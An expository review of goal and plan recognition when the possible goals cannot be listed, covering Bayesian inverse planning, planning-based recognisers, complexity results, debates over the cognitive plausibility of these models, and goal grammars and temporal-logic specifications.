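# Inferring Goals from Behaviour When the Possible Goals Cannot Be Listed

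## Goal inference and the assumption of a known list of goals

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to bring about by watching what they do. A neighbour who carries a ladder out of the garage may want to clear the gutters, pick apples or fetch a ball off the roof, and an onlooker will usually settle on one of these once the ladder is leaning against something. Psychologists study this ability as part of theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Computer scientists call the task goal recognition, or plan recognition when the observer also wants to infer the plan that leads to the goal. Researchers have proposed using it in robots that work beside people, in airport surveillance and in detecting intruders on computer networks.

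The standard method, Bayesian inverse planning, calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each goal on a list, assuming a roughly rational person had that goal. Each goal on the list is a goal hypothesis, and the goal space is the set of all hypotheses the observer could in principle consider. The experimenter writes the list in a laboratory study. Elsewhere, the goal space is often open-ended, meaning that it is infinite or too large to list, or that nobody has specified it in advance.

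### Bayes' rule with a planner inside it

Write g for a goal. Before seeing any action, the observer gives each goal a prior probability, P(g). The likelihood, P(actions | g), is the probability of the observed actions if g were the goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of the goal in the light of the actions:

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) × P(g) / Σ P(actions | g′) × P(g′)

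The sum below the line runs over every goal g′ in the goal space and makes the posteriors add up to one.

The likelihood is the hard part, because no one has recorded how often people who want apples turn left at the garage door. Inverse planning gets it from a planner, a program that takes a situation, a goal, and the available actions with the effort each requires, and finds a way to reach the goal with little effort. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this with a common description of vision as graphics in reverse. Graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. In the same way, an observer works back from a person's actions to the goal that planning turned into those actions.

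People do not always take the cheapest route, so the model has to leave room for error. The usual device is the noisy-rational formula for the probability of an action a in a situation s:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the lowest cost of reaching g when the first action is a, and the sum is over all the actions available to the person. The parameter β sets how strongly the person favours lower-cost actions.

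Suppose a walker is in a corridor, its goal lies to the east, and each step has a cost of 1. The route that starts west costs 2 more than the route that starts east, because the walker has to take a second step to undo the first. If β is 1, the walker steps east with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), which is 0.88, and west with probability 0.12. The probability of stepping east is 0.98 if β is 2 and 0.5 if β is 0.

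Now suppose there is a door at each end of the corridor, and the observer initially considers each equally likely to be the walker's goal. One step east has probability 0.88 if the walker wants the east door and 0.12 if the walker wants the west door, so the posterior for the east door rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step east multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 7.4, and raises the posterior to 0.98.

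The formula treats every departure from the most efficient route as random error, but people's departures often follow a pattern. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north. When this person sets off east, an observer who considers only distance finds the grocery and the workplace about equally likely, although the habit points to the workplace. GRAIL instead learns a separate model of behaviour for each goal from recorded examples. In a small grid world where walkers had fixed habits, it scored close to 1 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while a baseline that had learned optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Better data can thus correct a poor likelihood, but GRAIL still assumes that the list of goals is known.

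### Two founding versions

One version came from psychology. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) presented the noisy-rational formula as a theory of how people infer one another's goals, and the 2009 article developed it with three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched animations of an "alien" moving through a simple 17-by-9-square maze with three possible destinations, marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each destination was to be the goal.

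The viewers' ratings also depended on routes the alien didn't take. When a gap in the maze wall offered a short cut to B and the alien walked around the wall instead, viewers rated B as a less likely goal. Without the gap, they rated A and B about equally likely for the same path. A planner reproduces this without a special rule, because the gap makes a shorter route to B available.

In the first experiment, a model in which the alien could occasionally change its goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. Alone, this result is weaker evidence for inverse planning than it appears, because a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, reached 0.96. The difference was much larger in the third experiment, where people saw paths that bent at some midpoint and had to predict the alien's route from a new start. A model that allowed a stop on the way to the final goal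 reached 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the crude rule.

These experiments also show that the results depend heavily on the goal space. A model that allowed only one fixed goal per path fitted the first experiment best with β at 0.5, which implies a very erratic alien. When the model allowed the goal to change, the best value rose to 2. A wider set of goals can make sense of detours that look like noise under a narrower one. But Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and that a goal with enough stops along the way will fit any path exactly. To guard against this, they use a prior that gives less probability to more complex goals. The goal space was still finite. In the third experiment, the final goal and the one permitted stop could each be any square of a 136-square grid, which gives at most about 18,500 combinations.

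The other version came from automated planning. Earlier plan recognition systems matched observed actions against a library of stored plans. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) explains that researchers wanted to stop using these libraries because plans are laborious to collect or write by hand, and because the number of routes across a city is practically unlimited. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner that builds plans as needed. In this system, a situation is a set of facts, an action adds some facts and deletes others, and a goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

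Their test compares the lowest cost of any plan that reaches a given goal with the lowest cost of a plan that reaches it and includes the observed actions in the observed order. It keeps the goal if the two costs are equal and rules it out if the second is higher.

This 2009 rule only filters, and it assumes a perfectly efficient agent. A single wasted step can eliminate the true goal. In the following year Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned the comparison into a probability. For each goal G and observations O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that complies with O and the cheapest that does not. Calling the first cost minus the second Δ, the likelihood is

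P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ))

and Bayes' rule does the rest. This is the noisy-rational formula again, with two options, complying and not complying, in place of single actions.

One of their examples shows why the second cost matters. An agent on a grid can move only up, down, left and right, and its first move is up. Three goals lie above it, one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. The move is on a lowest-cost route to all three, so the 2009 filter keeps them all. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could have started sideways at no extra cost, whereas any other first move towards the goal straight ahead adds 2 to the cost. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for the goal ahead and 0.5 for each of the others, and equal priors then give posteriors of 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. Masters and Sardina later proved that comparing against the lowest cost by any route,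 as in 2009, gives the same result in less than half the time, except in cases like this one, where avoiding the observed actions forces a detour.

The method is simple because it relies on an approximation. For each goal, it compares the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many equally good plans there are of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half, when it should be one quarter. The method also has to run the planner twice for every goal.

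### Block Words

A game called Block Words recurs in this literature and is a convenient running example. Lettered blocks sit on a table, some stacked in towers. A builder moves one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The builder is making a tower that spells a word from top to bottom, and an observer tries to name the word before the tower is complete. Many moves only free a block lower down, so a letter the builder picks up may not be in the word.

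Ramírez and Geffner introduced the game in 2009 with a small example. Six blocks stand in one tower, S on T on A on R on E on Y, and the candidate words are "year", "yeast" and "tray". The observer sees the builder lift T off A, later lift R off E, and then pick T up again from the table. T goes on top in "tray", so the builder has to set it aside and come back for it. "Year" has no T, and "yeast" has its T at the bottom, so it can stay on the table. The shortest plan for "year" or "yeast" takes 14 actions, and every plan for either word that includes the observed moves takes more, which leaves "tray" as the only candidate.

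Their larger tests in 2009 used dictionaries of 20 words. The 2010 version also used 20, which meant solving 40 planning problems each time it inferred a goal. A planner that guaranteed optimal plans needed 20 to 35 minutes on average, depending on how much of the plan the observer saw. Across the earlier studies, the lists contained 5 to 20 words. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave participants no list. They told them only that the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, and let them type their guesses. Between 145 and 807 words qualified, depending on the blocks.

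### Four things that "open-ended" can mean

Despite that study's title, its list of 807 words is finite, and a computer can score every word on it. A large but finite goal space is the mildest case. The list exists, or a dictionary can supply it, and the difficulty is the time needed to go through it. Such a space is useful for research because an experimenter can compute the exact answer and compare a faster method's answer with it.

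In a combinatorial space, goals are combinations of parts, and the number of goals grows very quickly as parts are added. When Ramírez and Geffner modelled an intruder on a computer network, they used combinations of up to three attacks on three servers as the goals. Limits like these keep the list short. If any set of one or more facts can be a goal, 10 facts give 1,023 possible goals and 20 facts give more than a million. Block Words would also have a combinatorial goal space without its dictionary, since eleven different letters can form more than six and a half million eight-letter strings.

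Rules can also generate an infinite space of goals. A programming language has a finite grammar but infinitely many programs, because any program can be part of a longer one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) treats the intent behind a demonstration as a Python program, which can express subgoals, their order and continuous constraints such as positions. No observer can list every program in such a space, and a flat prior over it is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. The rules still define what counts as a goal, so an observer can use a prior that gives longer programs lower probability.

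Sometimes there are no rules either. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that helps a person cook. The person may ask for "a quick Italian dinner" and put water on to boil, but the same ingredients could make countless dishes. The robot has the full set of 30 possible goals in one version of the test and no set in the other. Nobody has formalised the space of things a person might want for dinner. It is also unclear when two descriptions name the same goal. An observer that treats "pasta with red sauce" and "pasta with tomato sauce" as separate goals will split the probability of a single dish between them.

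A method that succeeds in one of these cases may not work in another. For example, a faster planner reduces the time needed to go through a list of 807 words, but it doesn't help in a kitchen where there is no list of possible goals.

### Generating goals and evaluating them

An observer can use Bayes' rule to evaluate a hypothesis. If someone places N on G, the planner can calculate how well the word "song" explains the move. But the formulas above include no step for generating "song" as a hypothesis.

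The founding methods require the researcher to list the possible goals. In the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, both the viewers and the model were given the possible goals, marked A, B and C. Ramírez and Geffner define a recognition problem as a planning domain, a set of possible goals and a sequence of observations, so the goals are part of the input. Their planner removed the need for a plan library but not for a list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise observe that computational models of human goal inference explain how people weigh a small, fixed set of goals, but leave open how people come up with that set.

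One reply is that listing goals is also a way of generating them. Where a dictionary exists, the observer can score every word in it. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals, because the planner has to run for each goal at each step, so a list of 807 words takes about forty times as much computation as a list of 20. Whether better algorithms can avoid this growth is a question for complexity theory. Particle filters avoid the full list by keeping only a small weighted set of hypotheses, but they still need a way to choose which hypotheses enter the set.

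The assumption of a known list of goals has persisted through several changes of technique. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts the 2009 problem definition and assumes that exactly one goal in the set is correct. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to recognise goals, but still formally defines the problem with a finite set of candidates that includes the true goal. The method of Elhadad and colleagues depends on the list even more than a planner does, because it needs recorded demonstrations of each goal before it can recognise any of them.

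*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) comes closer to loosening the assumption. It uses a diffusion model, a network that builds plausible paths by removing noise step by step, to infer where a pedestrian, vehicle or robot is heading. The network takes a destination as a pair of coordinates rather than an entry in a fixed list, so a user can try new candidate destinations without retraining it. The user still has to specify the candidates, and the paper assumes that these are finite in number and known to the observer.

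## The computational complexity of plan recognition

An observer with a complete list of goals may still not have time to use it. A planner can take a long time to evaluate a single goal, and the list may be too long to go through. The same actions may also fit an enormous number of combinations of goals and plans. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, and its results differ for these three difficulties.

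### What makes a problem hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. When n rises from 20 to 60, n² increases by a factor of nine and 2ⁿ by a factor of about a trillion. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

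The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem.

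These labels describe the worst case, and an NP-hard problem can have many easy inputs. Researchers use parameterised complexity theory to look for the feature of the input that makes a problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f can grow very fast but depends only on k. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps is practical when k is 5, even if n is a million.

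### The cost of evaluating one goal

Inverse planning runs a planner for every goal, so it is at least as slow as planning. Planning with true-or-false facts, as in the work of Ramírez and Geffner, is PSPACE-complete. One reason is that plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or more than a million for 20 discs. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* notes that turning goal recognition into planning preserves this hardness.

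Particular domains can be easier. In Block Words, finding a plan is easy because the builder can put every block on the table and then stack the word. But the likelihood formula uses the length of the shortest plan, and finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard in general.

Landmarks offer a way around the planner. A landmark for a goal is a fact or action that every plan for the goal must include. In a method by Pereira and colleagues that the same paper describes, the score of a goal is the fraction of its landmarks that the observer has seen:

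score(g) = observed landmarks of g / all landmarks of g

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a program can find many of them in polynomial time by ignoring the facts that actions make false. It can do this before the person acts. Scoring the goals then takes time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of landmarks per goal and the number of observed actions.

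In the small Block Words example, the builder takes letters off a tower and then picks T up again. Every plan for "tray", "year" or "yeast" has to take the whole tower apart, so lifting T off A and R off E are landmarks for all three words. Picking T up from the table isn't a landmark for any of them, because even a builder who wants "tray" could have rested T on another block. The landmark score therefore doesn't count the one move that lets a planner single out "tray". In general, the score doesn't measure how much effort the observed actions would waste under each goal, and it isn't a probability.

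The score is therefore least reliable early on. In tests on four planning domains, with about 14 candidate goals per problem, the true goal was among the top-scoring goals 45% of the time when the recogniser was given a tenth of the actions, 69% with half of them and 99% with all of them. An assistant meant to help before the task is finished has to infer the goal early, when landmarks are least informative.

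### The number of goals

Suppose an observer considers G possible goals, gives the planner a budget of B search steps for each goal, and runs it again after each of T observed actions. The total is G × B × T search steps, or O(GBT), which grows linearly with G.

If the budget B takes a hundredth of a second and the observer sees ten actions, evaluating 20 goals takes 2 seconds, and evaluating the 807 words of the largest Block Words problem takes 81 seconds. Evaluating all the eight-letter strings that eleven different letters can form would take nearly eight days. If a goal can be any combination of 40 facts, the calculation takes about 3,500 years. Each extra fact doubles the number of goals, so with a planner that is twice as fast, the observer can add only one fact without increasing the total time.

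Whether the method counts as tractable depends on its input. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the list if the input is a written list of goals, but exponential in the number of facts if the input is a set of facts from which goals can be built. Limiting each goal to at most three of the 40 facts leaves 10,700 goals and cuts the calculation to about 18 minutes, but the observer can then never find a goal that combines more than three facts.

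Small test problems hide this growth. Geib points out in *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* that researchers test most plan recognition systems on libraries with very few top-level goals, although running time usually increases with the number of goals. Geib adds that when there are few kinds of action and many goals, a single action reveals little about the goal. For example, an intruder on a computer network almost always begins by scanning it, whether the aim is to steal data, shut down a service or route traffic through one of its machines.

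### The number of explanations

*A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* (Geib, Maraist and Goldman, 2008) defines an explanation as a set of plans, each with its goal, together with an assignment of the observed actions to those plans. The probability of a goal is the total probability of the explanations that include it, divided by the total probability of all explanations. This adds to the difficulty of using plan libraries, because a recogniser that works this way has to build every explanation, and a single goal can appear in thousands of them.

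Kautz and Allen, who gave an early formal account of plan recognition in 1986, preferred explanations that use as few plans as possible. Suppose a neighbour fetches a ladder, which fits clearing the gutters or picking apples, and then gloves, which fit clearing the gutters or pruning roses. Clearing the gutters explains both observations, so it is the minimal explanation. Finding the smallest set of plans that explains every observation is closely related to vertex cover, an NP-hard problem. If each plan is a dot and each observation is a line between the two plans that could explain it, the task is to choose the fewest dots such that every line touches a chosen dot.

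*Search Performance of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition in a General Model* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2010) describes how Vilain translated plan libraries into grammars in 1990, so that recognising a plan became parsing the observed actions like the words of a sentence. Vilain proved that the problem is NP-complete when the library includes general actions with more specific versions and lets some steps come in any order, and also identified easier cases. Ramírez and Geffner (2016) show how to translate a plan library into an ordinary planning problem. When the library is a context-free grammar, in which each rule replaces one symbol with a string of symbols, recognition becomes parsing a sentence with missing words.

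In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (2004), Geib counted the explanations that a recogniser must consider to avoid missing any. For some plan libraries, the number grows exponentially. According to Banerjee and Kraemer, it depends mainly on how many different actions can begin a plan and how many actions occur more than once.

The number of possible explanations for a person's actions depends on which steps can begin a plan. If a plan has nine different steps that can come in any order, and the observer sees each step once, the person may be making one attempt at the goal or be partway through several. There are 21,147 ways to divide the nine actions among attempts. If one particular step has to come first, only that step can start an attempt. The observer has seen it once, so the only explanation is that all nine actions belong to the same attempt.

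Geib and colleagues measured how the ordering of steps affects recognition time, using libraries of 100 goals and plans of nine actions. Their recogniser took an average of 7.4 milliseconds when the steps had a fixed order and 15,728 milliseconds when they had none. When only the first step in each group was fixed, the average was 6.6 milliseconds, so leaving the later steps unordered did not noticeably slow the recogniser. An older recogniser called PHATT couldn't solve the unordered problems within several minutes.

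The number of possible plans also grows rapidly with the depth of the library. In these libraries, each task has two alternative methods, and each method has three parts, which may themselves be tasks. Two levels of tasks give 16 ways to carry out one goal, three levels give 8,192, and four give more than a trillion, without counting the different orders of the steps. Mirsky, Galun and colleagues found in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (2022) that depth affected running time more than any other feature they varied.

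The number of explanations depends on the recogniser's assumptions. On a library for TinkerPlots, a program that teaches statistics to schoolchildren, PHATT produced 6,000 explanations for four observed actions, and a recogniser called SBR produced two. The library contains recursive rules, in which an action can include another copy of itself. PHATT can apply these rules repeatedly, while SBR uses only plans it built in advance.

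### One agent and many

Plan recognition can be fast even when there are many possible explanations, because an algorithm can sometimes compare them without listing them. Parsers for context-free grammars do this by storing only one copy of any part that several explanations share. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015) proved in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* that recognition with such grammars takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

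This result is compatible with Vilain's, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the library. An ordinary context-free grammar needs a separate rule for every possible order of the steps. A plan with nine unordered steps needs 362,880 rules, so the library itself grows exponentially with the number of unordered steps.

In multi-agent plan recognition, the observer has a table of what each agent did at each time and a library of team plans that specify what each team member does. The task is to cover every entry in the table exactly once with team plans whose total value is high enough. Banerjee and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete if the number of agents can vary, even when the table covers only one moment.

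The one-step case is hard because the observer must work out who is on a team with whom. Suppose every person in a room is doing something different, and each team plan in the library lists three of these activities. Deciding whether some selection of team plans accounts for everyone exactly once is an NP-complete problem called exact cover by sets of three. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten people into teams of any size, and more than 50 trillion ways to divide twenty.

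### Several goals at once

One person can also have several goals. Blokpoel's master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (2010), gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. He rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar, and she concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet.

Blokpoel first examined the three models that Baker and colleagues had tested in their mazes. The agent has one fixed goal in the first model, a goal that can change in the second, and a final goal with subgoals in the third. All three are tractable because each action depends on only a few variables, so an algorithm can work through the sequence of actions step by step. However, none of the models can represent two independent goals at once, except by treating every combination of goals as a separate goal.

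The more general model has k goal variables, and an action can depend on any of them. The input is a network of probabilities linking goals, situations and actions, and the observed situations and actions. The output is the most probable combination of values of the goal variables. Blokpoel proved that this problem is NP-hard. The probability of each action given the goals is part of the input, so the proof doesn't rely on the difficulty of planning.

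The proof is a reduction that translates every instance of 3SAT, a known hard problem, into an instance of goal inference. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is a set of up to three alternatives, such as "G1 is true, or G2 is false, or G3 is false". Each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause becomes an observed action. The action has probability 1 if the person's goals satisfy the clause and 0 if they don't. A combination of goals can therefore explain all the actions only if it satisfies all the clauses, so an algorithm that always found the best explanation would also solve 3SAT.

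Blokpoel's example has five goals and two clauses. The second clause is "G3 is true, or G4 is true, or G5 is false". Each clause rules out four of the 32 true-or-false combinations, leaving 24. An observer can check 32 combinations one at a time, but 100 goals would have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Blokpoel then asked which restrictions on the input would make the problem tractable:

| Restriction | Tractable? |
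|---|---|
| Few observations | No |
| Many observations | No |
| Few possible values for each goal, action and situation | No |
| Few goal variables (small k) | Yes |
| A best explanation with probability p close to 1 (small 1 − p) | Yes |

The reduction is the reason for the negative results. It needs only two values per variable, and adding uninformative observations lengthens the sequence without making the problem easier. A single observation is enough if one action represents the whole formula and the network can describe that action's probabilities compactly. The compact description is needed because a full table for 100 yes-or-no goals would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. When p is high, the rival explanations together have little probability, so a search can discard most of them early.

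When the result for small k is applied to a network of yes-or-no goals, k is the number of goals the observer is considering, whether or not the person has them. If someone is pursuing two of 500 possible goals, k is 500. *Intentional communication*, by van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, restates the condition in this way, as a small set of candidate goals. Blokpoel instead describes k as the number of goals the person may be pursuing at once, and argues that this number is small in everyday life.

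Using one variable for each goal the person is pursuing, with values that range over the whole goal space, doesn't solve the problem either. The proofs by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues in *Supplementary material for How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* assume that each variable has a bounded number of values, so their tractability theorem doesn't cover open-ended goal spaces. With 807 possible words and three in progress, there are more than 500 million ordered combinations.

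Van Rooij and colleagues studied how a receiver can infer what a sender is trying to communicate when the sender may also have practical goals. For example, a driver signalling to another car also has to stay on the road. Inferring the message is NP-hard, even if one message is much more probable than the others. To calculate that probability, the receiver has to sum over every combination of practical goals, and the number of combinations doubles with each added goal. The problem becomes tractable if there are few practical goals and also either few communicative goals or one clearly most probable message.

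### Approximate answers

Kwisthout (2015) reports that finding the most probable values of some variables, while summing over the others, is intractable both to solve exactly and to approximate. An approximation algorithm usually guarantees that the value of its answer, here the probability of the explanation, is within some bound of the best value.

The reduction from 3SAT shows why it is hard to guarantee an explanation whose probability is within a fixed factor of the best one's. Suppose an algorithm always returned an explanation at least a thousandth as probable as the best one. Whenever the clauses have a solution, the best explanation has a probability above zero, so the one the algorithm returns would too. Any explanation with a probability above zero satisfies all the clauses, so the algorithm would solve 3SAT. The same argument applies if the fraction is only a billionth.

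Estimating posterior probabilities by sampling is also intractable unless the network meets further conditions, as Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A sampler can still work well on many networks. The theorems only rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work on all of them.

### Could people be doing this computation?

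Some psychologists conclude from such results that the Bayesian account of goal inference must be wrong. Blokpoel quotes Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who would reject any NP-hard model of cognition, including approximate versions. Applied to goal inference, the argument runs as follows:

1. People infer goals by finding the most probable combination of goals, as the general Bayesian model specifies.
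2. This computation is NP-hard.
3. No brain or computer can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly.
4. People infer goals quickly in all the situations the model covers.
5. Therefore, people don't infer goals by this computation.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. People are quick in everyday situations, which may rarely resemble the instances that make the problem hard. Nobody has shown that people can quickly interpret a person with 100 interacting goals. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that sampling models have performed well in simulations, but they reply that the inputs in those simulations must have special properties that make them easy. A theory of goal inference should then specify those properties, because otherwise "everyday cases are easy" only restates that people are quick.

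Blokpoel identifies properties that would be sufficient to make the problem easy, which makes the theory testable. If people use the Bayesian model, they should be fast and accurate when there are few goals or when one explanation is much more probable than the rest, and they should become slow or make mistakes when neither is true. If they remained fast and accurate in such cases, either the model would be wrong or some other restriction would be making the problem easy.

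Another reply weakens the first premise to say that people only approximate the Bayesian answer, or behave as if they computed it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating the general model is also intractable. Levy (2025) argues in *Approximating Bayes* that it is unclear what it means for the mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds difficulties with three possible interpretations. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examined five ways of understanding "as if" and concluded that none removes the need for a tractable computation. These objections allow the narrower claim that people use a particular shortcut that works for particular inputs. Evidence about how people generate and sample hypotheses can test that claim.

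Simulating a person may also take less computation than simulating a perfect planner. People plan only a few steps ahead, so an observer can use a planner with a small budget, as some particle filters do. This reduces B in the O(GBT) bound and avoids the worst cases of planning, but it does not reduce G. Blokpoel's proof still applies, because it treats the probability of each action as already known.

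## Temporal logic and programs as languages for goals

Limiting the planner's computation makes each goal faster to evaluate, but no observer can evaluate infinitely many goals one by one. An infinite goal space is still usable if a finite set of rules generates the goals and gives each one a prior probability. Researchers have used small grammars, logical formulas and Python programs for this.

### A grammar that generates goals

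A grammar is a set of rules for building expressions out of parts. Take a kitchen with ten objects and a grammar in which a goal has one of three forms:

- "reach X", with probability 0.6, where X is any of the ten objects and all are equally likely
- "goal and goal", with probability 0.2, where the person can achieve the two parts in either order
- "goal then goal", with probability 0.2, where the order matters

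Two of the forms contain the word "goal", and the same rules apply again to each part, so three rules generate infinitely many goals.

The prior probability of a goal is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. "Reach tea" has probability 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. "Reach tea then reach cup" uses the "then" rule once and the "reach" rule twice, which gives 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.00072.

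Rules that refer to themselves could keep expanding a goal forever. Here a goal splits into two further goals with probability 0.4 and into none with probability 0.6, so each goal spawns 0.8 further goals on average. Because this is below one, the process ends with probability 1, and the average finished expression contains three "reach" parts. If the "and" and "then" rules had a combined probability of 0.6, each goal would spawn 1.2 more on average. A third of attempts to build a goal would then never end, so the probabilities of the finite goals would sum to only two thirds.

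Each extra object multiplies the probability of an expression by 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.012, which gives long goals a much lower prior probability than short ones. Some penalty on length is unavoidable because an infinite space of goals can't have a flat prior. The penalty also guards against the overfitting that Baker and colleagues warned about.

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) tested a grammar of this type against human judgement. The grammar combined locations with "and", "or" and "then", and its prior favoured short expressions. A person can often satisfy such a desire in several ways. For example, someone who wants either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone, can choose from three sequences. The model assumes that people tend to choose the sequence that takes the least effort, and it calculates the likelihood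 by summing over all of them.

This sum lets the model distinguish between desires that the same path satisfies. Suppose an agent visits A and then C, and the reverse order would have taken the same effort. Ignoring errors, the path has probability 1 if the agent wants "A then C" and one half if it wants "A and C", because half of the agents with the second desire would have gone to C first. If the agent takes the same path on two days, the probabilities are 1 and one quarter. The 33 participants, who judged 19 drawings of paths, also favoured the ordered desire, and more strongly after two days. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92. A simpler version, which kept the prior but checked only whether the path satisfied the desire, reached 0.80. But the participants rated only the three desires that the model had ranked highest, so the experiment doesn't show that they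 would have thought of those desires themselves.

### Requirements on the whole path

Ramírez and Geffner defined a goal as a set of facts that must hold at the end. Many everyday goals also restrict what happens along the way. For example, two people can lay identical tables even if only one kept their sleeves out of the centrepiece, and the final state doesn't show which.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such requirements. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of situations, called a trace. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) define a formula as either a basic fact or the result of applying "not", "or", "next" or "until" to shorter formulas. "Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations for combinations of these operators.

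| Formula | When a trace satisfies it |
|---|---|
| eventually p | p is true at some step |
| always p | p is true at every step |
| p until q | q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it |
| always (not p) | p never happens (a prohibition) |
| (not q) until p | p happens, and q doesn't happen before it (an order) |

A planner that handles only final states can imitate this by adding facts about the past, such as "a sleeve has touched the centrepiece", to its description of the situation. But each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible situations, and an observer who doesn't yet know the goal doesn't know which facts to add.

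### Inferring temporal goals from demonstrations

Shah, Kamath and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to formulas of this kind in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), they extended the method to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. They used only part of LTL, and every candidate formula combined conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the person must eventually complete, and constraints on the order of the subtasks. They also supplied the basic facts in advance, such as "the fork is in its place".

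Shah and colleagues use a likelihood that depends on the number of clauses in a formula. If each clause were equally likely to be true or false by chance, a demonstration would satisfy all N clauses with probability 1/2ᴺ. A formula that the demonstration satisfies therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ, and one that it violates gets a very small value. If five demonstrations all satisfy one extra clause, that clause raises the likelihood by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. When they tried a likelihood that did not depend on the number of clauses, the posterior favoured simple formulas that contained little information about the task.

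They tested the method on 71 demonstrations in which six people laid a table with up to eight pieces. The large plate had to come before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The inferred formulas shared over 90% of their clauses with the true one, but the result depended on the prior over orderings. With a prior that arranged the subtasks in separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With a prior that arranged them in branching trees, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this rule, which people probably followed out of habit.

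Treating every clause as a coin toss is crude. "Never touch the ceiling" is true of almost any way of laying a table, so satisfying it is hardly evidence of a goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, instead compare the demonstrator with someone who acts at random. Let n be the number of demonstrations, s the fraction that satisfy a formula, and r the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If s is at least r, the weight of the formula is

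exp(n × [s ln(s / r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s) / (1 − r))])

and otherwise it is zero. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, the weight simplifies to (1/r)ⁿ. With five demonstrations, a formula that random actions satisfy half the time has a weight of 32, one that they satisfy 1% of the time has a weight of ten billion, and one that they always satisfy has a weight of 1.

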